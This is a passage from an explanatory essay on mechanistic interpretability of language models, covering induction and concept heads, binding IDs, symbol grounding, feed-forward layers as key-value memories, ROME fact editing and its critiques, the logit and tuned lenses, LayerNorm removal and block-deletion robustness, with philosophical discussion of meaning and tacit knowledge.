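3. The induction head copies "Virtanen" to the second "Mrs", which makes it more probable as the next token.

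The first head's output affects where the second head attends. This requires at least two attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in models with only one. The mechanism doesn't depend on statistics about which words usually follow which, since it worked on random tokens repeated three times.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head in four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion weights. They call these concept induction heads. If a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", an ordinary induction head attends to the next token to copy, while a concept induction head attends to "wing", the end of the word, and copies the whole word.

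Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head contributes by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated text. Without its strongest token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat nonsense, but it could still translate a list of words. Disabling its concept heads made it worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, though it could still copy word for word. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". The results for Pythia were less clear. In at least some models, heads can therefore move something that words with similar meanings share, as well as the identity of a token.

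### Keeping the pairs straight

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. The model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this text pairs Bob with Thailand, so that pairing has to be somewhere in the activations.

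Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the vectors of a name and its country. For country a in pair k, the vector would be

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends on the country and b(k) only on the pair. They estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 examples and used it to swap the countries' tags in a model with about 30 billion weights. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they swapped the names' tags as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes even worked fairly well for the capitals, with 71% accuracy where guessing would give 33%.

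A head could compare such tags through W_QK and copy the country through W_OV, though Feng and Steinhardt only speculated about the heads. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports evidence from computer code, where the same variable name recurs. Disabling the eight heads that most strongly linked a name's occurrences reduced a model's ability to fill in missing variable names much more than disabling eight random heads did.

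The tags seem to record order, as in "first pair" and "second pair", and this becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to twenty groups such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Order worked well for groups at either end but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. There the models relied more on two other methods:

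- The lexical method uses the word in the question. The vector at "pie" can contain information about "Ann", so the question "What does Ann love?" can lead to it directly.
- The reflexive method uses a pointer to the answer itself. "Who loves pie?" needs this, because the causal mask keeps information about "pie" out of the vector at "Ann".

A simple model that combined all three methods reproduced the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. So the mechanism seen in the short examples is only part of how models track which items are paired.

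### A theory of word meaning

Philosophers disagree about how much a sentence's content depends on context. Suppose somebody paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" may be true when a decorator says it and false when a botanist does. Contextualists conclude that context can shift what any word contributes, even if the word, unlike "I" and "here", does not require it. They call this modulation. Radical contextualists add that a word's fixed meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of a true or false claim. Semantic minimalists reply that the fixed meanings of words give each sentence a literal content, whatever else its speaker conveys.

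Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that the transformer suggests a position between these. Grindrod assumes that the model interprets its input and that the interpretation lies in the vectors after attention has acted on them. On this view, a word's starting vector, which comes from the embedding table, is its standing meaning. Attention can change the starting vector of any word, which makes the theory contextualist. But the starting vector has the same format as the finished one and already carries information about meaning. In BERT, an older transformer, the starting vectors nearest to that of "horse" include those of "horses", "dog" and "cattle". So the theory keeps the minimalists' standing meanings, though attention almost always modifies them, and it has no obvious place for a fixed meaning of the whole sentence.

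Grindrod finds a similar combination for polysemy, where one word has several related senses. "Book", for example, can mean an object or what is written in it. Some theorists think a word has a core meaning that context modifies. Others think it has a continuous region of possible meanings and needs no core. A transformer combines the two views, because it has a core, the word's starting vector, and can move it to any of indefinitely many points.

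The contextualist half of the argument needs more evidence than a change in a word's vector, because the vector can change without the word's meaning changing. An early head adds the information that "Mrs" came before to the vector at "Virtanen", and binding adds a tag to the vector at "France", but both names keep their meanings. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because these vectors also carry information about other tokens. A minimalist could therefore say that the part of the vector for "green" that carries its standing meaning stays the same while other information accumulates. To establish modulation, we would need to identify the directions that carry a word's sense and show that context changes the vector along them. Comparisons with human ratings, like Rivière and Trott's, come closer to showing this than the equations do.

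Another problem is that Grindrod locates a word's interpretation in the vector at that word. BERT can draw on the words on both sides, but in the models behind chatbots, the causal mask prevents the vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" from using information from "river". In the later layers, that vector also has to help predict the next token, so it is a doubtful candidate for the model's interpretation of "bank".

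Grindrod sets the feed-forward layers aside because context enters through attention. But any account of how context shapes a word's contribution should include these layers, since they process what attention brings in. In the toy example, the neuron strengthened the lean towards water.

The theory treats unrelated meanings the same way as related ones, which Grindrod admits is counterintuitive. The neighbours of "rock" in BERT include both "boulder" and "punk". It is hard to see what core meaning could unite them, and there may not be one. In the toy example, "bank" starts at (1, 1), the sum of a water vector and a money vector, and context strengthens one of them. This is more like two dictionary entries than one core meaning, and "book" could work the same way. A word with a single starting vector could therefore have either one core meaning or several separate meanings.

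Some readers will reject the assumption that language models interpret anything. Grindrod's fallback is that a transformer can still serve as a scientific model of how a system could have these linguistic abilities. This claim is much weaker, but none of the objections above refute it.

### From the scene to the word

People learn many words when the things those words name are in front of them. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, asked whether a model trained only to predict tokens would learn to use a scene in this way. Their first data came from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children whose transcripts include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two separate tokens, an environment token for the notes and another for speech, so at the start of training the two tokens for "book" had no more in common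 than the tokens for "book" and "horse".

For the test they used 100 common nouns, each with ten contexts that the model had not seen in training. In a matched context, a note says that the child asked for a new book, the child says "I love this", and the test measures how probable the speech token "book" is as the next word. In a mismatched context, the note mentions one of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy". Surprisal is −log P, the same quantity as the training loss. The grounding information gain for a word v is the average difference in surprisal:

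G(v) = average over contexts c and other nouns u of [ s(v in speech | c, u in the note) − s(v in speech | c, v in the note) ]

A positive gain means that the matching note makes the word easier to predict.

Wu and colleagues trained each kind of model from five random starting points. In transformers, surprisal in the matched contexts kept falling during training, while in the mismatched ones it soon levelled off at a high value. To check whether the models had merely learned which tokens tend to occur together, the researchers counted the 512-token stretches that contained both tokens for a noun. Early in training, these counts predicted fairly well which nouns had large gains. Later they predicted less, even as the gains kept growing. The models had therefore learned more than how often the tokens occur together, but the counts ignore the tokens' distance and order, so finer statistics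 might still explain the gains.

The link depended on a few heads in the middle of the network. Wu and colleagues estimated how much each attention weight affected the loss, and picked out "aggregate" heads, for which at least 30% of that effect ran from the environment token to the position just before the speech token. A 12-layer model had about seven of them per context by step 20,000, mostly around layers 7 and 8. Setting their outputs to zero raised surprisal well above the level for an equal number of random heads:

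| Training step | Nothing deleted | Aggregate heads deleted | Random heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

With natural logarithms, the rise in surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62 means that the typical probability of the right word fell from about 0.8% to 0.4%. "Gather" heads, which collect information from earlier tokens at the environment token, did not matter here. At step 20,000, surprisal was 4.69 with these heads removed and 4.79 with the same number of random heads removed.

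LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses everything so far into a running state, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs being unable to retrieve a particular earlier item by its content. Mamba-2, a newer design that also keeps a running state, did show the effect, so standard attention is not essential. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on abstract patterns and on binding, and found signs of binding tags even in plain feed-forward networks with no attention. In their experiments, the variety of the training data mattered far more than the network's design. LSTMs may have failed at Wu and colleagues' task for reasons that do not apply to every network without attention.

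Wu and colleagues then replaced the notes with photographs. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into a series of vectors, and the language model learned to predict a dialogue about the photograph. For the mismatched version, an image generator painted over the object. The gain was smaller but again grew during training. This time they counted a head as an aggregate head if at least 70% of the effect from the image came from the region showing the object. At step 300,000, deleting these heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while deleting random heads raised it to 8.11. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model for text and images, they saw heads with similar patterns but did not test them systematically.

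### Has the model connected words to things?

The text-only experiment shows less than the word "grounding" suggests. If the transcribers had written their notes in Finnish, the training, the formula and the heads could have been the same, and we would say the model had learned to translate nouns. The transcriber saw the book, but the model received only another token. Wu and colleagues themselves say these experiments can be viewed as studies of symbol binding, or how symbols are connected to one another.

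The photographs add a causal path that starts outside language. A dog reflects light into a camera, the image network turns the picture into vectors, and heads carry information from the dog's part of the picture to the point where the model predicts "dog". Painting over the dog makes the word less probable, though a stricter control would also paint over an equally large piece of background, because the editing might disturb the model. This path is still closer to the connection with perception that the philosopher Stevan Harnad asked for in 1990. But the vectors might be about dog-like patterns in photographs rather than about dogs, and the connection doesn't extend to a model that has only received text.

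Deleting heads shows that a model needs a particular route, but not that the information moved along it has meaning. Induction heads work on random tokens, so moving the right item to the right place cannot by itself be a semantic process. Binding has a stronger claim to being semantic. "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand" contains the same words as the sentence with the countries swapped, and differs in meaning only because the pairs differ. Any system that understood either sentence would need something like the tags to track who lives where. If the vectors for "Alice" and "France" have content, the tags combine them into something that could be true or false. Otherwise, the tags just keep track of which meaningless items go together, as a database does. This evidence suggests that routing is necessary for understanding a sentence, but that its semantic value depends on whether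 the vectors it moves have content.

The attention head in the toy example could help with "bank" only because the vector for "river" already pointed towards water. In trained models, much of the information that heads pass on may come from the feed-forward layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that those layers matter most for encoding knowledge about cultures, and suggests that attention heads help to retrieve it.

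## What do the feed-forward layers store?

A language model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris", although the prompt does not contain that word. The link between the tower and the city must therefore come from the model's weights. The feed-forward layers are the obvious place to look for it, because they hold about two-thirds of the weights in each block of the original transformer design.

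### Keys and values

As a sum over its m neurons, and without the biases, a feed-forward layer is

FFN(x̂) = f(k₁ · x̂)v₁ + … + f(k_m · x̂)v_m

where the key kᵢ is a row of W₁ and the value vᵢ is a column of W₂. This form, which Ferrando and colleagues use, suggests reading the layer as a memory: the better the incoming vector matches a neuron's key, the more of its value the neuron adds to the stream. In the toy model, the first neuron's key (1, −1) matches a lean towards water, and its value (2, −2) strengthens it.

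A neuron's key and value resemble those in attention, except that the neuron's are fixed weights. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out the resemblance when they introduced the transformer, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022).

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated what the feed-forward weights store in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons at random, ten from each layer. They ran the model on every sentence in the training text, measured each chosen neuron's activation after every token, and collected the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 had in common. They found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

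In layers 1 to 9, the patterns mostly concerned wording. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Another, in layer 5, responded mainly to text ending in "press", and its examples included both players pressing a button and people talking to the press, so it seems to detect the string rather than either meaning. Patterns of subject matter became more common from layer 10 upwards. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, whatever the last word was.

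Geva and colleagues tested what the values contribute by multiplying each one by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final vector, and noting the top token. They compared this with the token that came next in the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected from guessing. The values there clearly carry information about what comes next, but very few neurons simply pair a pattern with the word that follows it. The lower layers may use different directions from the final layer, in which case this test would not show what their values do.

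A feed-forward layer's output usually combines the contributions of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

Since one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, many researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the model's own keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as those features.

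### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

None of this shows which weights the model uses for a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached that question with a method they call causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
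3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one of the recorded vectors back, and see how much of the probability returns.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token, over a run of neighbouring layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

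They tested this by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the matrix W₂ of one layer as the memory. The key k* is now the whole list of neuron activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over about 50 short random texts that precede the name. The value v* is an output vector that would make the model predict "Rome", which an optimiser searches for while trying to leave predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" as they were. The new matrix W₂′ has to turn k* into v* and disturb other outputs as little as possible. For any list of activations k, it gives

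W₂′k = W₂k + r(v* − W₂k*), where r = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia. If k is k*, then r is 1 and the output is exactly v*. For other subjects, suppose that C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0). A subject with activations (0, 1) has an r of 0, so its output stays the same, but the output for a subject with activations (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% of the change made for the target. An edit can therefore affect other subjects whose activations resemble the target's.

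After the edit, the model described the Eiffel Tower as "the symbol of Rome" and placed it opposite St Peter's Basilica. When Meng and colleagues changed attention weights in a late layer instead, the model repeated the new claim in its original wording, but still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was.

A larger test used CounterFact, a set of false statements compiled for the purpose. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the statement itself and for paraphrases, and how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of a single layer on the new statement.

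| | New answer | New answer to paraphrases | Right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new answer but spread it to other subjects. ROME mostly avoided this.

### From the subject to the answer

Because of the causal mask, the vector at the end of "Eiffel Tower" can't reflect whether the text will go on to mention the tower's city, height or builder. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that the models they studied handle this by first gathering many facts about the subject and later selecting one. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and about the same number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion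 weights.

Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the end of the subject's name by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 top tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the top tokens in the upper layers were uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with about 4% for the average of the starting vectors in GPT-2 XL. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers in a row at that position reduced the number of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues call this buildup of information about the subject "enrichment".

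The selection happens at the last position in the prompt. The researchers stopped this position from attending to chosen words over a few neighbouring layers by setting entries of the causal mask to −∞. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the words for the relation, such as "is owned by", had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and then retrieve the answer from the enriched subject.

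In 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's answer as its top token when read through the unembedding matrix. Just before that, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000th, so attention had done more than pass on the vector's top token. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading vectors from the middle of the network this way is only an approximation, but the experiments that block or delete parts of the calculation support the same conclusion.

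### Does an edit show where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits to confirm that they had found where the model keeps its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits to individual facts succeed at the layers identified by tracing. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. Meng and colleagues had edited layer 6 of this model, but for many facts the tracing pointed to other layers, such as 16 to 20.

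Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work best at the layers where tracing located a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing may have had little variation to explain because edits succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

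The skip connections suggest why an edit might work in the wrong place. A layer that contributed nothing to "Paris" can still add a vector that pushes the stream towards "Rome". The optimiser searches for any output with this effect and does not have to find or delete the old association. Interventions on activations can mislead in a related way. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that such interventions may activate dormant pathways that the model does not normally use.

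More recent work treats a fact as spread over several layers. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a successor to ROME that edits several layers. They then compared the model before and after the edit using a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the feed-forward layers with features that are easier to interpret. Features for the Louvre, French port cities and the French Revolution disappeared, and new ones responded to Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes.

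The edit had changed much more than the probability of one word. But many of the new features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the end of the tower's name, where the editing method writes its changes, so their position is little evidence of where the original model stored the fact. Some features also appeared after a dozen unrelated edits and probably reflect the editing itself. The transcoder also fitted the edited model less well than the original. To test whether the new features affected the answer, Friedman and Song activated the top 5% of them in the unedited model, for 24 edits. This raised the score of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their overall influence on the answer. Their selection was hardly better than this simpler one at suppressing the old answer.

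All these experiments used small models that were not mixtures of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the neurons in the experts chosen by the router contribute to the sum. A fact about the Eiffel Tower might be stored in one expert or spread across all the experts that the router tends to choose for "Tower". If the router's choice varied with the earlier text, an edit to one expert would work in some contexts and fail in others. The lookup tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash might also store some associations that an older model would have to store in its neurons.

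### Are stored associations knowledge?

People often say that a model "knows" that Paris is the capital of France. On a common view, knowledge requires justified true belief, and it is doubtful that an activation or a matrix could count as such a belief. Budding (2025) sets aside this sense of knowledge in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* and argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

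Davies places tacit knowledge of a rule between explicitly containing the rule, like an entry in a database, and merely behaving in a way that happens to fit it. A network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about tourist attractions might have memorised the answer to each question separately. Or it might have one internal state that causes the answer "Paris" to every question about the Eiffel Tower, and another that causes the answer "Berlin" to every question about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies calls such a state a causal common factor. Both kinds of network could give the same answers, but only the one with common factors would have tacit knowledge. Intervening on their internal states can distinguish them, since changing a common factor changes a whole family of answers, while changing a memorised pair affects just one.

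Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail a further requirement, that related inputs must share some property that sends them to the same common factor. The representation of "coffee" in "drinking coffee" would differ from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the network would have nothing constant to respond to. Budding replies that it is enough for related inputs to have similar vectors. A transformer's embedding table arguably meets even the strict requirement, because it gives a token the same vector in every context. In later layers the vectors vary with context, which is why ROME averages k* over many texts. An edit based on this average still works for most paraphrases, which supports Budding's weaker requirement.

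Budding's main evidence for common factors also comes from Meng and colleagues. If one state is responsible for all the answers about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing it should change the answers to paraphrased questions but not the answers about other landmarks. ROME's edits mostly did both. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, since neither result was perfect and Hase and colleagues had cast doubt on the tracing.

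The edits work much less well on prompts that don't name the subject. The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* describes tests of ROME, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt about Rome that didn't mention the tower led to text about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris still produced text that placed the tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave the new answer when the prompt named her, but still gave French when the prompt described her through one of her films. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement in reverse need separate edits.

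Edits can also affect completions about unrelated subjects. The post mentions another project in which a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

Whether Budding's argument holds depends on which answers the common factor has to explain. The edits behave roughly as Davies requires for questions that name the Eiffel Tower and ask where it is, but not for questions about what follows from its being in Rome. A person who learned that the tower had moved would, for example, stop looking for it in Paris. On this evidence, a model could have tacit knowledge of an association from a name to a place, which is considerably less than knowing that the tower is in Rome.

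A defender of Budding could reply that these failures come from ROME rather than the model. The original association may still be intact, and able to support answers in both directions, if the edit only overrides it. That's fair, but an override would also weaken the positive evidence. Every prompt that names the tower passes through the vector at the end of its name, so an override there would change the answers to all the paraphrases even if each had originally relied on a different state. A better test would leave the weights alone and trace many differently worded questions about one fact, including some that don't name the subject, to see whether they all depend on the same activations.

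### Where the division of labour breaks down

Together, these experiments suggest that feed-forward layers supply facts and attention heads select the one relevant to the prompt. This is a useful rough description of GPT-2 and GPT-J, but attention heads also supply facts, and feed-forward layers also select among them.

Geva and colleagues checked whether attention heads hold facts in their weights. For each head, they combined W_OV with the token table to see which output tokens the head would promote if it attended to a given word. In 30.2% of the cases where attention had produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of those in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for a token of the subject's name. The weights of such a head can turn "Beats Music" into "Apple" even if the enriched vector for "Beats Music" doesn't already contain "Apple". In GPT-2 XL, about 150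 heads held such associations, and some held hundreds. Feed-forward layers can also deliver the answer at the end of the prompt, where the right token ranked first in their output at some layer in 31.3% of the prompts.

This overlap is less surprising because ROME's view of W₂ as a memory would fit any matrix, including W_OV. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* makes the more general point that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a system of keys and values built from its training examples. The key-value reading of feed-forward layers therefore does not show by itself that a model stores its facts there.

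Keys and values do not have to store facts. For example, a layer that receives a single number x could have two ReLU neurons, with keys 1 and −1 and a value of 1 for each. Its output would be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. Because the layer gives the right result even for numbers that never occurred in training, it is more natural to say that it computes the answer than that it retrieves a stored one.

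## Does meaning appear at one layer?

Attention heads and feed-forward layers both supply facts by adding vectors to the residual stream. There might be a single layer where a model identifies "bank" in "river bank" as land beside water, and several experiments suggest this happens in the middle of the network. But since each layer only adds to what is already there, meaning could also build up over many layers rather than appear at one.

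### The final vector as a sum

In a standard transformer with L blocks, the vector at the end of the stack is

x_final = x₀ + A₁ + F₁ + A₂ + F₂ + … + A_L + F_L

where x₀ is the token's starting vector, and Aᵢ and Fᵢ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers in block i. For "river bank", the toy model's sum is (1, 1) + (1.16, 0.60) + (0.59, −0.59), which comes to (2.76, 1.01) if we don't round the terms first.

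The terms depend on one another, because each layer computes its output from the sum so far. The key of the toy's first neuron is (1, −1), and its dot product with the starting vector (1, 1) is 0, so all of the neuron's activation comes from what the attention head added. Elhage and colleagues calculate the strength of such a connection by multiplying the later layer's input weights by the earlier layer's output weights. They call the result virtual weights, and the method works even if many other layers lie between the two.

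Anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Halfway through a 50-block model, the earlier feed-forward layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons' outputs therefore have to overlap, and a layer that picks out one of them will usually pick up a little of some others.

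### Predictions before the last layer

Because the final vector is a sum, we can stop adding early and see what the model would predict from the partial sum. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The lens normalises the vector from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. In the toy example, the lens gives "flooded" a probability of 0.50 at the start, 0.57 after attention and 0.70 after the feed-forward layer.

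The post applied the lens to GPT-2 with 48 blocks. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last block. For example, the early guesses for the word after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive".

A different network could do the same computation but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then show nothing sensible. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Skip connections make it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

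The lens shows only information that already resembles a prediction. In a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became its top guess only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" until then, in a form the lens did not pick up.

For some models the lens works badly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two of them, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first adjusts the vector from layer ℓ with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ:

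TunedLens_ℓ(x) = LogitLens(A_ℓx + b_ℓ)

They trained these adjustments to match the model's own final probabilities rather than the actual next token, so training did not encourage the lens to learn things the model had not. They also found that the directions that most influenced the lens had an unusually large influence on the model. With the adjustments, predictions moved steadily closer to the final one from layer to layer, in models of up to 20 billion weights.

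An adjustment trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but less well on distant ones. So the layers share a vector space only approximately, and the direction for a property can change with depth. This may be why Geva and colleagues could make little sense of the lower feed-forward layers when they multiplied those layers' values directly by the unembedding matrix.

### What normalisation changes

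Normalisation removes a vector's size, so the prediction depends on its direction. We also can't split the credit for a prediction exactly among the terms, because normalisation divides each term by a number that depends on all of them.

In the toy example, the logit of "flooded" exceeds that of "lent" by 0.84. If we treat the final RMS as fixed at 2.08, attention contributes 0.27 of this difference, the feed-forward layer 0.57 and the starting vector nothing. If we instead subtract attention's output from the final sum and recalculate the RMS, the remaining vector is (1.59, 0.41), its RMS is 1.16, and the difference grows to 1.02. By this measure, attention's output directly reduced the lead of "flooded", because it is weighted less strongly towards water than the rest of the sum, and adding it makes the difference smaller after division by the RMS. The head was still essential, since without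 it the neuron would have had nothing to respond to.

The discrepancy is large in real models too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of measuring a head's direct effect in the smallest GPT-2. The two measurements differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect.

Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalisation from trained models, extending Heimersheim's work on the smallest GPT-2 in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm step with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the models, so they changed one step at a time and trained the model a little after each change.

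This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered collection of text, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than for the best version with LayerNorm, a difference that lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 3% to 10%. The two measures of a head's effect now agreed exactly. On the unfiltered collection, though, the largest model had enormous losses on a very small number of passages.

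The altered models were overconfident. This is partly explained by a few "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer, which have large output weights but affect the logits of all tokens about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so these neurons can only affect them through normalisation. Without normalisation, adding (3, 3) to the toy's final vector would raise both logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. With normalisation, the longer vector is scaled down more, so the difference between the logits shrinks and the probability of "flooded" drops from 0.70 to 0.59. When Baroni and colleagues disabled three such neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, its loss rose, but disabling them in the version without LayerNorm made no difference.

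In GPT-2, normalisation seems to have little effect on what the model predicts and rather more on how confidently it predicts it, so it is unlikely to play a semantic role. However, other layers may have taken over some of its function during retraining, and Baroni and colleagues did not test more recent models.

### Deleting and swapping blocks

If the meaning of a word appeared at one particular block, deleting that block should do serious damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. The skip connection carried the stream past each deleted block.

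They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy without retraining, but the damage depended heavily on the block's position. Deleting or swapping the first block was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was also catastrophic in some. Deleting or swapping middle blocks had little effect, and swapping did less harm than deleting.

From these results and further measurements on sixteen models in five families, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

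1. **Assembling words from tokens.** Attention in the early blocks goes mostly to nearby tokens. One head in an early layer of a Pythia model moves information from the pieces of words such as "refurbishments" to the last piece.
2. **Building features.** The stream comes to carry more information about the meaning of words in context, but the logit lens still shows no confident prediction.
3. **Forming predictions.** From about the middle of the network, neurons appear that make particular tokens more probable. They are most common at around 85% of the depth.
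4. **Sharpening predictions.** In the last few blocks, neurons that make particular tokens less probable outnumber them. In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the conference version of the study, this stage has the name "residual calibration".

In the third stage, many neurons contribute to one prediction. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several of the neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

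For the last stage, they ran some blocks twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the network made the predictions more definite, and repeating earlier blocks had a weaker effect of the same kind.

Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. They think the network is robust to a missing block because its skip connections let many short routes work in parallel, so the other blocks still contribute to the same prediction.

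This is evidence against meaning appearing at any single middle block. It doesn't show that a model could work without all its middle blocks, since each test changed only one block or one pair. The next token is also often easy to predict, so a model might lose some of a text's meaning and still get most tokens right. But results on three standard benchmarks were similar, with changes to blocks at either end doing much more damage than changes in the middle.

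### What peaks in the middle

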